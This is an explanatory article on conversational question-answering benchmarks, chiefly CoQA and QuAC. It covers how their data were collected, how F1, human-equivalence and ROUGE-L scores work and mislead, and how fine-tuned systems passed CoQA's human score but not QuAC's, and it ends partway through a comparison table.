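# Conversational question-answering benchmarks, from CoQA and QuAC to several documents and step-by-step answers

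## What a conversational question-answering benchmark measures

Conversational question answering is the task of answering a series of questions in which later ones may depend on earlier questions and answers. A benchmark for the task consists of texts, linked questions about them, reference answers, and a rule for scoring a system's answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare systems and track progress. Two large English-language ones appeared in August 2018: CoQA, from Stanford University, and QuAC, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and three American universities. Later benchmarks have added searching large collections, combining information from several documents, and setting out the steps of a practical task.

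The older benchmarks have gained a reputation for being easy. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Conversational Question Answering in Multi-instructional Documents*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote that advanced large language models (programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it) had made earlier benchmarks "relatively easy to tackle", and they presented their own, InsCoQA, as more challenging. Both claims rest on scores, which have peculiarities that affect any comparison.

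### The single-question predecessor

Tests with one question at a time came first, and SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, became the standard one. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online for a fee) to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs from 536 articles. Every answer is a span, a continuous stretch of words copied from the text, and every question makes sense without the others.

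Systems caught up with people in under two years. In January 2018, Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* reported scores of 82.44 for Alibaba's system and 82.650 for Microsoft's, against 82.304 for people. Alibaba's system beat the human score by about 0.14 points.

SQuAD left out two kinds of questions that people really ask, questions that can't be answered from the text and follow-ups. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions, each with a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph. A type of model that had scored 85.8 on the old version scored 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. Two months later, CoQA and QuAC added follow-ups.

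### The task

A system receives a passage, the conversation history and a new question, and must answer the question. A turn is one question with its answer, and the history is all the turns before the current one.

*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) illustrates this with a short story about Jessica, who is turning 80 and expects a visit from her granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh. The questioner begins with "Who had a birthday?" (Jessica) and "How old would she be?" (80), then asks whether she planned to have any visitors (yes). The next two questions are "How many?" (three) and "Who?" (Annie, Melanie and Josh). Without the earlier turns, a reader couldn't tell that these two questions are about the visitors, and might answer "Jessica" to the second.

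Understanding a question in a conversation can require two skills. One is reference resolution, which means finding what a word such as "she" or "it" stands for, and the other is restoring words that the questioner left out, so that "Who?" becomes "Who were the visitors?". Reddy and colleagues examined 150 CoQA questions and found that 49.7% contained an explicit back-reference such as "he" or "it", 19.8% depended on the conversation history without containing one, and 30.5% stood alone. Choi, He and colleagues (2018) found that 86 of 100 sampled QuAC questions needed context to resolve a reference, though more of the references pointed to the subject of the article than to something in the earlier dialogue.

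To test how much the history matters, Reddy and colleagues gave people 300 questions of one or two words and varied how many earlier turns they could see. People scored 19.9 out of 100 with no history, 79.8 with one previous turn, 85.3 with two, and 86.4 with the whole conversation. The researchers chose very short questions because these probably depend on the history most, so the figures overstate the effect for CoQA as a whole. They still show that the dependence is mostly on the last two turns.

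**Spans and free-form answers.** QuAC's answers are spans of the source text. CoQA allows free-form answers, so "Three" can be correct although no stretch of the story gives the number. Even so, CoQA tests reading in context far more than writing. About a third of its answers do not occur word for word in the passage, and in a sample of those, 78.8% were "yes" or "no". Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, calculated from 50 passages that a system could score 97.8 on CoQA if it got the "yes", "no" and "unknown" answers right and copied the best span for every other question.

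When the passage does not answer a question, the correct response is "unknown" in CoQA and "no answer" in QuAC. Such questions make up 1.3% of CoQA and 20.2% of QuAC. QuAC has more because its questioners saw only a heading and an introduction and had to guess what the section might contain, while CoQA's questioners read the passage. The larger the share of unanswerable questions, the higher a program can score by declining every question, because declining correctly earns full marks. Such a program would score 22.5 on QuAC and 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0.

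**Gold history.** The questions in a benchmark are fixed in advance, and each one follows from what a human answerer said, not from what the system under test said. The usual solution is to put the human reference answers into the history in place of the system's own. If Q stands for a question, G for its human (or "gold") answer and M for the system, the answer to the fifth question is

A₅ = M(passage, Q₁, G₁, Q₂, G₂, Q₃, G₃, Q₄, G₄, Q₅)

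If a system wrongly answers "Two" to "How many?", the history it receives with the later question "Who?" still contains the correct answer, "Three". Supplying the correct answers keeps the questions coherent and the test easy to run, but Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) objected in *Ditch the Gold Standard* that nobody corrects a system's earlier answers in real use.

### From words to scores

The simplest measure is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. Most conversational benchmarks rely instead on word-overlap F1, which gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as unordered collections of words, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and combines two fractions:

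precision = words in common ÷ words in the system's answer

recall = words in common ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "Annie, Melanie and Josh" and a system answers "Annie and Melanie", all three of the system's words appear in the reference, so precision is 1. They match three of the reference's four words, so recall is 0.75. F1 is 1.5 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.86, which researchers usually report as 86. The exact-match score is 0.

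An example from Reddy and colleagues shows the weakness of counting words. Asked "did Jenny like her new room?", one person answered "she loved it" and another "yes". Both answers are right, but they share no words, so the F1 between them is zero. The standard remedy is to collect several references for each test question (four in CoQA, five in QuAC) and score the system against the one it matches best. This helps only if one of the references uses the same words as the system.

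The human score measures one person's answers against other people's answers to the same questions. It falls below 100 because people word things differently. SQuAD's first version compared one person's answer with the remaining answers but compared systems' answers with all of them, which gave systems an advantage. Rajpurkar and colleagues, writing about SQuAD 2.0 in 2018, thought that relying on a single person's answers had probably also made this human score too low.

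CoQA and QuAC use a fairer calculation to compare systems with humans. They hold out each reference answer in turn, take its highest F1 against the remaining references, and average the results to get the human score. They score systems against the same reduced sets, so humans and systems have the same number of references to match.

Suppose that three of Jenny's four annotators wrote "yes" and the fourth wrote "she loved it". Each "yes" matches another "yes" and scores 100, while "she loved it" matches nothing and scores 0, so the human score on this question is 75. A system that answers "yes" scores 100, because every reduced set still contains a "yes". It scores higher than the annotators because it chose the most common wording, even though it had no more information about Jenny than they did.

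Disagreement between annotators also lowered the human score on SQuAD. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) described a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, to which one person answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". The recommended pace for annotators was 24 seconds a question. A human score is best read as a measure of agreement among hurried annotators, and it depends on how researchers collect and filter the answers. CoQA's human F1 is 88.8, partly because the extra annotators saw the original answer after each of their guesses, which raised human F1 by 5.4% in a pilot. QuAC's is 81.1, but Choi and colleagues first removed questions on which human F1 fell below 40, roughly a tenth of the total. With those included, it is 74.7.

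**Human equivalence.** Choi and colleagues worried that average F1 could mislead when a question has many valid answers, because a system that happens to match one reference exactly gains points that hide its failures elsewhere. They introduced the human equivalence score (HEQ), which counts only whether the system's F1 equals or exceeds the human F1. On the Jenny question, a system with an F1 of 100 gets the same credit as one with 75. HEQ-Q is the percentage of questions on which the system meets this standard, and HEQ-D is the percentage of dialogues in which it does so on every question.

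HEQ-D is very demanding because a system must match people on every question in a dialogue. QuAC's dialogues average about seven questions. If a system matched people on 90% of questions and its failures fell at random, it would match them on every question in only 48% of seven-question dialogues.

Some benchmarks, including InsCoQA, score longer answers with ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference answer, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference answer. Wu and colleagues weight precision and recall equally, so the final formula is the same as for F1, and they calculate the score once over words and once over characters.

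The table below shows both measures for four possible answers to CoQA's question "Who?" The only reference answer is "Annie, Melanie and Josh", and punctuation is ignored.

| Answer | Is it right? | Word-overlap F1 | ROUGE-L (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie and Melanie | One visitor missing | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Josh, Annie and Melanie | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Annie, Melanie and Jessica | One name wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 |
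| Her granddaughter, her daughter and Josh | Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Neither measure ranks the two correct answers highest. F1 scores the reordered list correctly, but both measures score the answer with a wrong name higher than the one that identifies two visitors by their relation to Jessica.

Evidence from real systems supports this. Li and colleagues had people question four systems about QuAC passages and judge the replies. The judges accepted 82.6% of the answers from a system built on BERT, an early language model from Google. That system's word-overlap F1 on QuAC was 63.2. The two numbers come from different questions and scales, so the gap between them does not measure error. But Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to open-ended questions, for which no list of references can include every good answer. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) likewise concluded that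 exact match and F1 understate how well models do on span-answer tests. Many newer benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, such a judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items, more often than a cut-off based on ROUGE did.

### Trained systems, prompted systems and saturation

A score also depends on how the model was prepared. A fine-tuned model has been trained further on the benchmark's training questions, and CoQA and QuAC each supply many thousands of these. A zero-shot model gets only instructions, and a few-shot model also gets a handful of worked examples, but neither is trained further. Fine-tuning teaches a model the style of answer the benchmark expects as well as the material. A model that has never seen CoQA may answer "Who had a birthday?" with "Jessica had a birthday",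 which is correct but scores 0.5 against the reference "Jessica" because two of its three counted words are not in the reference.

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the human score or the maximum that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. SQuAD became saturated. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) reported that the best systems exceeded people by 8.3 points of exact match on the first version and by 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0, where the human entry ranked 30th on the public leaderboard. They attributed part of this gap to problems on the human side of the comparison, including low pay and errors in the reference answers. A benchmark can therefore become saturated well before systems read as well as a careful person.

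A benchmark can also be saturated for one kind of system and not another. By early 2023, fine-tuned systems had little room left to improve on SQuAD 2.0. ChatGPT, used zero-shot, still scored about 20% below the best systems, according to a study that Tedeschi and colleagues cite.

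## 2018: CoQA and QuAC

CoQA and QuAC both paired crowdworkers online, had one ask questions about a text while the other answered, and kept the conversations as test material. Unlike QuAC, CoQA let the questioner read the text.

### Collecting CoQA

Reddy and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them around 8 to 15 dollars an hour. Applicants first took a test on the guidelines, which 57% of 960 passed. The software then paired two workers on a passage, and each turn went like this:

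1. The questioner, with the passage in view, types a question. If it contains a word from the passage, the interface suggests a different wording.
2. The answerer highlights the part of the passage that supports the answer. This evidence is the rationale.
3. The interface copies the highlighted words into the answer box, and the answerer edits them into a natural reply.
4. The questioner sees the reply, though not the rationale, and asks the next question.

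One conversation was about the 2013 election for governor of Virginia. The first question was what the candidates were running for. The answerer highlighted "The Virginia governor's race" and shortened it to "Governor". The next question was "Where?", and the answerer shortened the same words to "Virginia".

CoQA's questioners had to avoid the passage's vocabulary so that a program could not find answers just by matching words. Answerers had to stay close to that vocabulary so that different people's correct answers would share enough words to be scored by word-overlap F1. The second rule worked well. Answerers changed something in 78% of answers, but often only a capital letter or a punctuation mark. 37% of answers match the passage exactly, and 66.8% match ignoring case and punctuation. The remaining answers are mostly "yes" and "no", while 14.3% of them are small wording changes (such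 as "the heavy ax" becoming "an ax"), 5.1% are counts, and 1.8% are choices between options in the question.

The rule for questioners was less effective. In their sample of 150 questions, Reddy and colleagues found that 29.8% still shared a content word with the rationale. For example, "Who had to rescue her?" was matched with a sentence saying that the coast guard rescued a woman named Outen. Another 43.0% paraphrased the rationale, as when "Did the wild dog approach?" was matched with a sentence saying that the dog "drew cautiously closer". The remaining 27.2% required an inference, such as working out whether Joey is male or female from the passage's use of "him".

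CoQA's questions are also shorter than SQuAD's, averaging 5.5 words against 10.1, and more varied. Nearly half of SQuAD's questions are "what" questions, while many of CoQA's begin with "did", "was", "is" or "and".

Partners could flag each other for vague questions or wrong answers, and could settle disagreements about the guidelines in a separate chat window. If no partner turned up within a minute, one worker could play both roles. About 12% of the data came from workers doing this, and the researchers used that portion only for training.

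Extra annotators supplied the additional reference answers for the development questions (which researchers use to tune their systems) and the test questions. Later questions depend on earlier answers, so the annotators had to keep to the original conversation. To help them do this, they saw the original answer after guessing each one themselves. For example, if the first answerer had called Ken Cuccinelli "a Republican candidate", the questioner would not have gone on to ask which party he belonged to.

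CoQA's passages came from seven kinds of sources. The researchers used software to select passages with several people or things, several events and many pronouns, because passages about a single subject tend to lead to questions about only that subject. They cut long articles to the first few paragraphs.

| Kind of text | Source | Passages | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | MCTest, an earlier reading test | 750 | 211 |
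| Literature | Project Gutenberg, a free library of older books | 1,815 | 284 |
| School English exams | RACE, a collection of exam questions | 1,911 | 306 |
| News | CNN | 1,902 | 268 |
| Encyclopedia articles | Wikipedia | 1,821 | 245 |
| Reddit | Writing Prompts, a collection of amateur fiction | 100 | 361 |
| Science | AI2 Science Questions | 100 | 251 |

The Reddit and science passages appear only in the test set, so scores on them measure how well a system handles kinds of text absent from the training set. Each of the other five sources contributes 100 passages to the development set, 100 to the test set, and the rest to the training set.

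### Collecting QuAC

Choi and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk, but they gave the two workers unequal roles, a student and a teacher. The text is one section of a Wikipedia article, such as "Origin & History" from the article on Daffy Duck. A turn has these steps:

1. The student, who sees the section's heading and the article's opening paragraph, types a question.
2. The teacher, who also sees the section itself, selects one span of at most 30 tokens as the answer, or marks the question as having no answer. (A token is a word or a punctuation mark.)
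3. The teacher adds two signals. One is "yes", "no" or neither, and the other tells the student to follow up, that following up is optional, or not to follow up.
4. The student reads the answer and the signals and asks the next question.

In QuAC's Daffy Duck dialogue, the student asked whether Daffy was the star of his first film. The teacher marked "no" and selected words describing him as barely more than an unnamed bit player, whereas in CoQA the answer could have been just "No".

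QuAC includes the follow-up signal because the student cannot tell which parts of the hidden section are interesting. In a successful dialogue about the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, the student first asked whether he was known for being intelligent. The conversation moved on to his hobbies and the books he had written, and then to his plagiarism in one of them, which the student probably would not have known to ask about at the start.

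A QuAC dialogue was supposed to end after twelve answered questions, after more than two unanswerable ones, or when either partner chose to stop. One dialogue about the Norman invasion of Ireland ended after the student got no answer to whether invasions were common, who led this one, or whether England defeated the Irish armies. Choi and colleagues paid workers for each completed turn, about 33 cents a question on average, and raised the rate as a dialogue grew longer.

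QuAC's extra annotators also saw the original answer after giving their own, so this practice alone cannot explain why human scores are lower on QuAC than on CoQA.

### The kinds of text

Researchers sometimes describe both benchmarks as tests on stories, which is half right for CoQA and misleading for QuAC. Wu and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2024 that the benchmarks use "narrative texts like news articles and story excerpts". Children's stories, literature and Reddit passages make up 32% of CoQA's 8,399 passages, or 54% with news, and some of the exam passages are probably stories too. But more than a fifth of the passages come from Wikipedia, and only 9% are children's stories, which Wu and colleagues also give as a typical source.

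QuAC uses text from Wikipedia rather than excerpts from stories. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Question Answering in Context*, it contains 8,854 sections from 3,611 articles. Most are about people. In a pilot study, Choi and colleagues found that workers needed less background knowledge to write good questions about people, so they filtered out most other subjects. They also kept only articles that at least 100 others linked to, and the resulting selection is biased towards entertainers. A section of a biography usually recounts events in order, so there is some reason to call it "narrative", but the text is factual prose from an encyclopedia and the questions ask what happened in somebody's career.

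### What hiding the text changed

The two benchmarks are similar in size and quite different in shape.

| | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | about 127,000 | 98,407 |
| Conversations | about 8,000 | 13,594 |
| Average length of the text | 271 words | 401 tokens |
| Questions per conversation | 15.2 | 7.2 |
| Average question length | 5.5 words | 6.5 tokens |
| Average answer length | 2.7 words | 14.6 tokens |
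| Yes/no questions | 19.8% | 25.8% |
| Unanswerable questions | 1.3% | 20.2% |

CoQA and QuAC differ most in the length of their answers, which are longer in QuAC. A CoQA questioner can see a name or a date in the passage and ask for it, but a QuAC student doesn't know what the section contains and has to ask something broader. In *Conversational Machine Comprehension*, a review of work on the two benchmarks, Gupta, Rawat and Yu (2020) attributed QuAC's longer answers to these open-ended questions. Reddy and colleagues pointed to the teacher, who has a reason to reveal more because the student needs material for the next question.

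Other differences between the benchmarks might also have lengthened QuAC's answers. For example, QuAC's teachers had to select a span even for a yes/no question, while CoQA's answerers could reply in one word. This explains little of the difference in length, because CoQA's answers still average only a little over three words when "yes", "no" and "unknown" are excluded.

The rule that answers must be spans also explains little about answer length. SQuAD's answers are spans from Wikipedia, as QuAC's are, but its questioners could see the text, and its answers average 3.2 words. QuAC's answer lengths support the explanation about teachers. Answers average 15.1 tokens in the training set, which contains only the teachers' answers, and 12.3 in the development and test sets, which also include answers from extra annotators. Choi and colleagues noted that these annotators had no dialogue to keep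 going and gave less information.

A section on the baseball pitcher Satchel Paige shows how open the questions can be. The student asked how he did with the Birmingham Black Barons, and Hugging Face lists five people's answers. One chose his record of seven wins and one loss in 1927, another his results over the next two seasons, and a third a brawl in his first big game. The other two chose a sentence saying that he threw hard but was wild and awkward. All of these answers are reasonable, but most share few words. Three of the student's eight questions had no answer in the section, including how Paige felt about the move to Birmingham. The student asked two more questions after the third unanswerable one, so the limit on such questions cannot have been strict.

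*Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021) reports that 54% of QuAC's questions and 38% of CoQA's are non-factoid, meaning that a name, number or other short fact will not answer them. The gap is real, but the two percentages measure slightly different things. Choi and colleagues got the first by labelling 100 questions by hand. The second matches the share of CoQA's answers that are not names, noun phrases, numbers or dates, and about half of those answers are "yes" or "no". Many yes/no questions ask for a simple fact, so 38% probably overstates how many of CoQA's questions are open-ended.

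Students who cannot see the text also ask for anything else of interest. Such requests make up 11% of QuAC's questions and about 3% of CoQA's, according to *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency*. Some students seem to have used a stock phrase, since "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" appears word for word in published dialogues about Gaelic Ireland, the politician Scott Walker and the actor Gary Oldman. Although this is an odd question for a curious reader, it made sense for workers who were paid by the turn and could lose the dialogue by asking too many unanswerable questions.

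Researchers disagree about whether letting the questioner see the passage makes a better test. Chiang, Ye and Chen (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*, thought QuAC's approach of hiding it was closer to practical use, because real users ask questions when they are not reading the text. Choi and colleagues similarly compared QuAC's questions to real search-engine queries, and added that students who do not know the answers cannot simply rephrase the text. Reddy and colleagues accepted that CoQA's questions could never be fully independent of the passage. But its questioners could check each answer immediately, which helped produce high agreement between people.

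CoQA is the better choice for measuring whether a system has understood a particular question, because most of its questions have one short answer. QuAC is closer to how people look things up, but its questions are vaguer and its score is less reliable.

### Drilling down and changing topic

Yatskar compared the conversations by labelling the questions on 50 texts from each benchmark's development set. The most common behaviour in both was drilling down, or asking for more about the topic under discussion. For example, a questioner who has just learned the Sherpas' name for Mount Everest asks whether it is a holy site for them. The next most common was a topic shift, or asking about something new.

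| Share of questions | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling down | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Changing topic | 21.6% | 35.4% |
| Returning to an earlier topic | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Asking what a term means | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Rewording an earlier question | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The pattern fits what each questioner could see. A CoQA questioner can work through a paragraph detail by detail, while a QuAC student who gets no answer, or a signal not to follow up, has to try something else. Gupta and colleagues cite Yatskar's comparison but give a lower figure for drilling down in CoQA, about 60%, and list changes of topic among the features it lacks. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Yatskar's counts. Gupta and colleagues may have confused drilling down with another figure in the comparison, the share of a text's sentences that a conversation covers.

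That share is 63.3% in CoQA and 28.4% in QuAC. Whether questioners could see the text explains only part of the difference. CoQA's conversations have about twice as many questions and shorter texts, which works out to one question for every 18 words, against one for every 56 tokens in QuAC. CoQA's questioners also had instructions to keep asking until they had covered the full story and not to dwell on a few sentences. CoQA therefore tests a system on more of each text than QuAC, which covers only the parts a student's questions happened to reach.

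In both benchmarks, conversations tend to start near the beginning of the text and move towards the end, usually in small steps. Choi and colleagues divided each section into twelve equal parts and found that the next answer was most often in the same part as the last one or in a neighbouring part. The answers in a typical dialogue came from about five of the twelve parts, and students asked least about the middle. Later questions were also more likely to be unanswerable.

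The datasets differ in both the number and the kind of unanswerable questions. Yatskar sorted these questions, along with those in SQuAD 2.0, into five types. SQuAD 2.0's questioners saw the paragraph and wrote unanswerable questions on purpose.

| Why the question has no answer | Example | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text could have included the information but doesn't | January's record high, in an article on extreme temperatures | 16.1% | 71.2% |
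| The text is about something else | Earthquakes in California, in an article on Southern California | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| The question combines names and terms into nonsense | An "infinite hierarchy" that implies something about graphs | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| The question assumes something false | When a correlation is positive, if the text says it is always negative | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| The question asks for the opposite of a stated fact | Who did not cause the end of the Holy Roman Empire | 16.1% | 0.0% |
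| The question does have an answer | (labelled wrongly) | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Most of QuAC's unanswerable questions are ones that a person might well ask an encyclopedia, so they test whether a model notices that information is missing. Many of SQuAD 2.0's are misleading questions that only someone who had read the paragraph would write, and the model has to notice that the question itself is faulty.

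A system's ability to decline to answer has almost no effect on its CoQA score. Yatskar's sample of CoQA contained five questions marked unanswerable, and two of those had answers. Reddy and colleagues also found that people agreed least on unanswerable questions, with a human F1 of 72.3, compared with 89.9 on the rest.

### The first scores

Reddy and colleagues trained several systems on CoQA, and Choi and colleagues trained several on QuAC. All scores below are word-overlap F1 on the test set.

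| Benchmark | System | How it answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Seq2seq | Writes an answer word by word | 26.3 |
| CoQA | PGNet | Writes word by word and can copy words from the passage | 44.1 |
| CoQA | DrQA | Copies a span | 52.6 |
| CoQA | DrQA + PGNet | Finds a span, then rewrites it | 65.1 |
| CoQA | Augmented DrQA | Copies a span or says "yes" or "no" | 65.4 |
| CoQA | People | | 88.8 |
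| QuAC | InferSent | Copies the sentence most similar to the question | 20.8 |
| QuAC | Position guess | Guesses from the location of the previous answer | 31.5 |
| QuAC | Logistic regression | Picks a sentence using word matches and position | 33.9 |
| QuAC | BiDAF++ | Copies a span, using the last two turns | 60.1 |
| QuAC | People | | 81.1 |

On CoQA, the best system scored 23.4 F1 points below people. It was a version of DrQA, which could only copy text from the passage, so the researchers added the words "yes" and "no" to the end of every passage. This change raised F1 by 12.8 points overall, and from 7.9 to 75.7 on development questions whose answer was "yes".

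Augmented DrQA did poorly on other free-form answers. It scored 8.8 on counting questions, where people scored 88.3, and 0.0 on questions that offered a choice, such as whether Jenny was older or younger. The combined system, which could rewrite what it found, scored 24.8 on counting questions and 46.4 on choice questions. It still scored slightly lower than Augmented DrQA overall because such questions are rare.

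On CoQA, Augmented DrQA scored lower on children's stories (66.0) and literature (63.3) than on Wikipedia (71.3) and news (71.0). The researchers suggested that a shortage of training passages lowered the score on children's stories. The system averaged 67.6 on the kinds of text it had trained on and 60.2 on Reddit and science passages, which it had not trained on. Human scores fell only from 89.4 to 87.4 between the same two groups.

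In the sample of 150 questions, the system's F1 score was 75.5 on questions that shared a word with the evidence and 62.6 on paraphrased ones. People scored 91.7 and 88.8. The system evidently relied on word matching, although the sample is small.

That kind of matching was nearly useless on QuAC. Choosing the sentence most similar to the question scored 20.8, which is worse than declining every question (22.5). This is another consequence of hiding the text from the students, who could not borrow its words. Guessing from the previous answer's position did better, because each answer tends to be near the one before it.

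The strongest system, BiDAF++, was a version of a model that had scored 82.7 on the first SQuAD, but on QuAC it scored 21 points below people. It matched or exceeded the human F1 on 54.8% of questions, but did so on every question in only 4.0% of dialogues. The system had more trouble locating short answers than long ones, although people agreed more on short answers.

Measured against human agreement, CoQA and QuAC were about equally difficult for systems like BiDAF++. Yatskar trained this model on CoQA in September 2018, with minor changes to handle "yes" and "no", and it scored 67.8. That was 21.0 points below people, the same gap as on QuAC. Comparing one model on both benchmarks is fairer than comparing the raw scores, which may make QuAC look harder but also reflect differences in systems, scoring and human agreement. Trained systems later passed the human score on CoQA but not on QuAC.

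Models trained on only one of the two datasets did poorly on the other. In Yatskar's experiments on development questions, BiDAF++ scored 60.6 on QuAC when trained on QuAC, but 31.2 when trained only on CoQA. On CoQA, it scored 67.6 when trained on CoQA, 41.4 when trained on SQuAD 2.0, and 29.1 when trained only on QuAC. SQuAD 2.0 contains no conversations, but like CoQA it has short answers and questioners who could see the text. For this model, those similarities seem to have mattered more than the conversational form that CoQA shares with QuAC.

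## 2018 to 2022: trained models pass the human score on CoQA but not on QuAC

CoQA and QuAC each had a public leaderboard. Teams submitted systems trained on the published questions, and the organisers scored the systems on a hidden test set. In September 2018, the model BiDAF++ was 21.0 F1 points below the human score on both benchmarks. Six months later, a system had passed the human score on CoQA. On QuAC, the best system was still 4.8 points short in August 2022.

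### CoQA: 65.1 to 90.7 in a year

The table shows the main steps on the leaderboard that Reddy and colleagues run. An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained models.

| Date | System | Team | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2018 | DrQA + PGNet | Stanford University | 65.1 |
| 6 October 2018 | FlowQA | Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence | 75.0 |
| 29 November 2018 | SDNet (ensemble) | Microsoft | 79.3 |
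| 3 January 2019 | BERT + Answer Verification | Sogou | 82.8 |
| 25 January 2019 | BERT + MMFT + ADA (ensemble) | Microsoft Research Asia | 86.8 |
| 29 March 2019 | Google SQuAD 2.0 + MMFT (ensemble) | Microsoft | 89.4 |
| 5 September 2019 | RoBERTa + AT + KD (ensemble) | Zhuiyi Technology | 90.7 |
| 22 April 2020 | TR-MT (ensemble) | WeChat AI | 90.7 |
| | People | | 88.8 |

The last entry, in May 2020, scored 78.2. Fine-tuned systems had saturated CoQA more than a year before OpenAI presented its large language model GPT-3 in mid-2020.

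The first big gain came from a better way of using the conversation history. Earlier systems took a model built for single questions and added the previous turns to its input. Huang, Choi and Yih (2018) argued in *FlowQA* that this ignored the computation behind the previous answers. Such a model represents each word of the passage as a list of numbers, which it revises several times as it relates the word to the question and to the rest of the text. FlowQA carries these numbers over from one question to the next, separately for each word, and so keeps track of which part of the passage the conversation has reached.

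One CoQA story shows why that matters. The narrator is lonely after his father's funeral, takes in a stray cat, and says five years later that he and the cat saved each other. The right answer to "What did he feel?" is "lonely" if the conversation is about the funeral and "we saved each other" if it has moved on to the later years. When Huang and colleagues removed the mechanism, F1 on the development questions fell from 76.2 to 72.5 on CoQA and from 64.2 to 62.1 on QuAC.

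The second gain came mainly from pretraining on ordinary text rather than from methods designed for conversation. Google's BERT first learned from large amounts of text by guessing hidden words and judging whether one sentence followed another, and teams then fine-tuned it on CoQA's questions. In February 2019, an anonymous entry labelled as a baseline, which was simply a large BERT model fine-tuned on CoQA, scored 81.4. That was 6.4 points above FlowQA, which was designed specifically for conversations.

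Microsoft's researchers trained a model on several related reading tasks together, then fine-tuned it on the target task. In both stages they also trained it on language modelling to prevent overfitting. This method is "MMFT" (multistage multitask fine-tuning) in the table.

### What "human parity" meant

Microsoft Research's *Machine Reading Systems Are Becoming More Conversational* (2019) described Microsoft as the only team to have reached "human parity" on CoQA. The claim was correct for average word-overlap F1, on which Microsoft's ensemble scored 89.4 and people scored 88.8. The best single model the team submitted the same day scored 87.8.

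The ensemble also did well on unfamiliar kinds of text. It scored 89.9 on the five kinds it had trained on and 88.0 on the Reddit and science passages. That is a drop of 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the human score and 6.6 for Stanford's first entry.

A system can beat CoQA's human score just by choosing the most common wording, so matching that score doesn't mean it reads as well as a careful person. CoQA's passages are also short. Microsoft Research itself wrote that general reading comprehension "remains an unsolved problem".

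Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part II* interpreted the later score of 90.7 as "roughly 17% fewer mistakes" than a person would make. The figure seems to come from comparing their distances from 100, 9.3 points for the system and 11.2 for people. This comparison counts every lost point as a mistake, but the person who answered "she loved it" instead of "yes" lost points without making one.

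### The RoBERTa system

RoBERTa is a version of BERT with a better training recipe. Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering*, fine-tuned it on CoQA to copy a span or answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". They then added four steps:

1. **Rationale tagging.** The researchers trained the model to label every word of the passage as inside or outside the rationale (the evidence that CoQA's answerers highlighted), as well as to answer the question.
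2. **Adversarial training.** They slightly altered the numbers that represent each word, in a direction that made the model's errors worse, and trained the model to answer correctly anyway.
3. **Distillation.** They trained several copies of the model from different random starting points and averaged the probabilities that the copies gave to each possible answer. They then trained a new copy to match these averages as well as the reference answers.
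4. **Post-processing.** If a question offers a choice between "walk" and "ride" and the model copies "walked" from the passage, a program replaces it with the most similar option, "walk".

On the development questions, RoBERTa scored 89.5 before any of these steps. The steps added 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 points in turn, for a total of 91.3, so most of the system's score came from the pretrained model. An ensemble of nine models reached 91.8. The researchers chose the nine from 68 candidates with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best selections so far. Without post-processing, the nine scored 91.5, compared with 91.2 from averaging all 68.

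Little room was left. Ju and colleagues estimated that a system limited to copying spans and answering "yes", "no" or "unknown" could score at most 95.1 on these questions, 3.3 points above their ensemble. (Yatskar's estimate of 97.8 came from only 50 passages.)

Some of the remaining errors were real mistakes. When asked how many factors contribute to endemism, the system copied "Physical, climatic, and biological factors" when the answer was "Three". Most of the others were differences in wording, such as "mother" for "Sandy's mother" or "driving off in cab" for "Drove off in the cab".

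### QuAC: a slower climb

Several teams submitted systems with the same name to both leaderboards, so their scores can be compared directly, though the versions may differ in details. The "Gap" columns give the distance from the human score, which is 88.8 on CoQA and 81.1 on QuAC.

| System | CoQA F1 | Gap | QuAC F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF++ | 67.8 | −21.0 | 60.1 | −21.0 |
| FlowQA | 75.0 | −13.8 | 64.1 | −17.0 |
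| BERT with two earlier turns | 78.7 | −10.1 | 64.9 | −16.2 |
| ConvBERT (single model) | 86.8 | −2.0 | 68.0 | −13.1 |
| XLNet + Augmentation | 89.0 | +0.2 | 71.2 | −9.9 |
| TR-MT (ensemble, winter 2019–20) | 90.2 | +1.4 | 74.4 | −6.7 |

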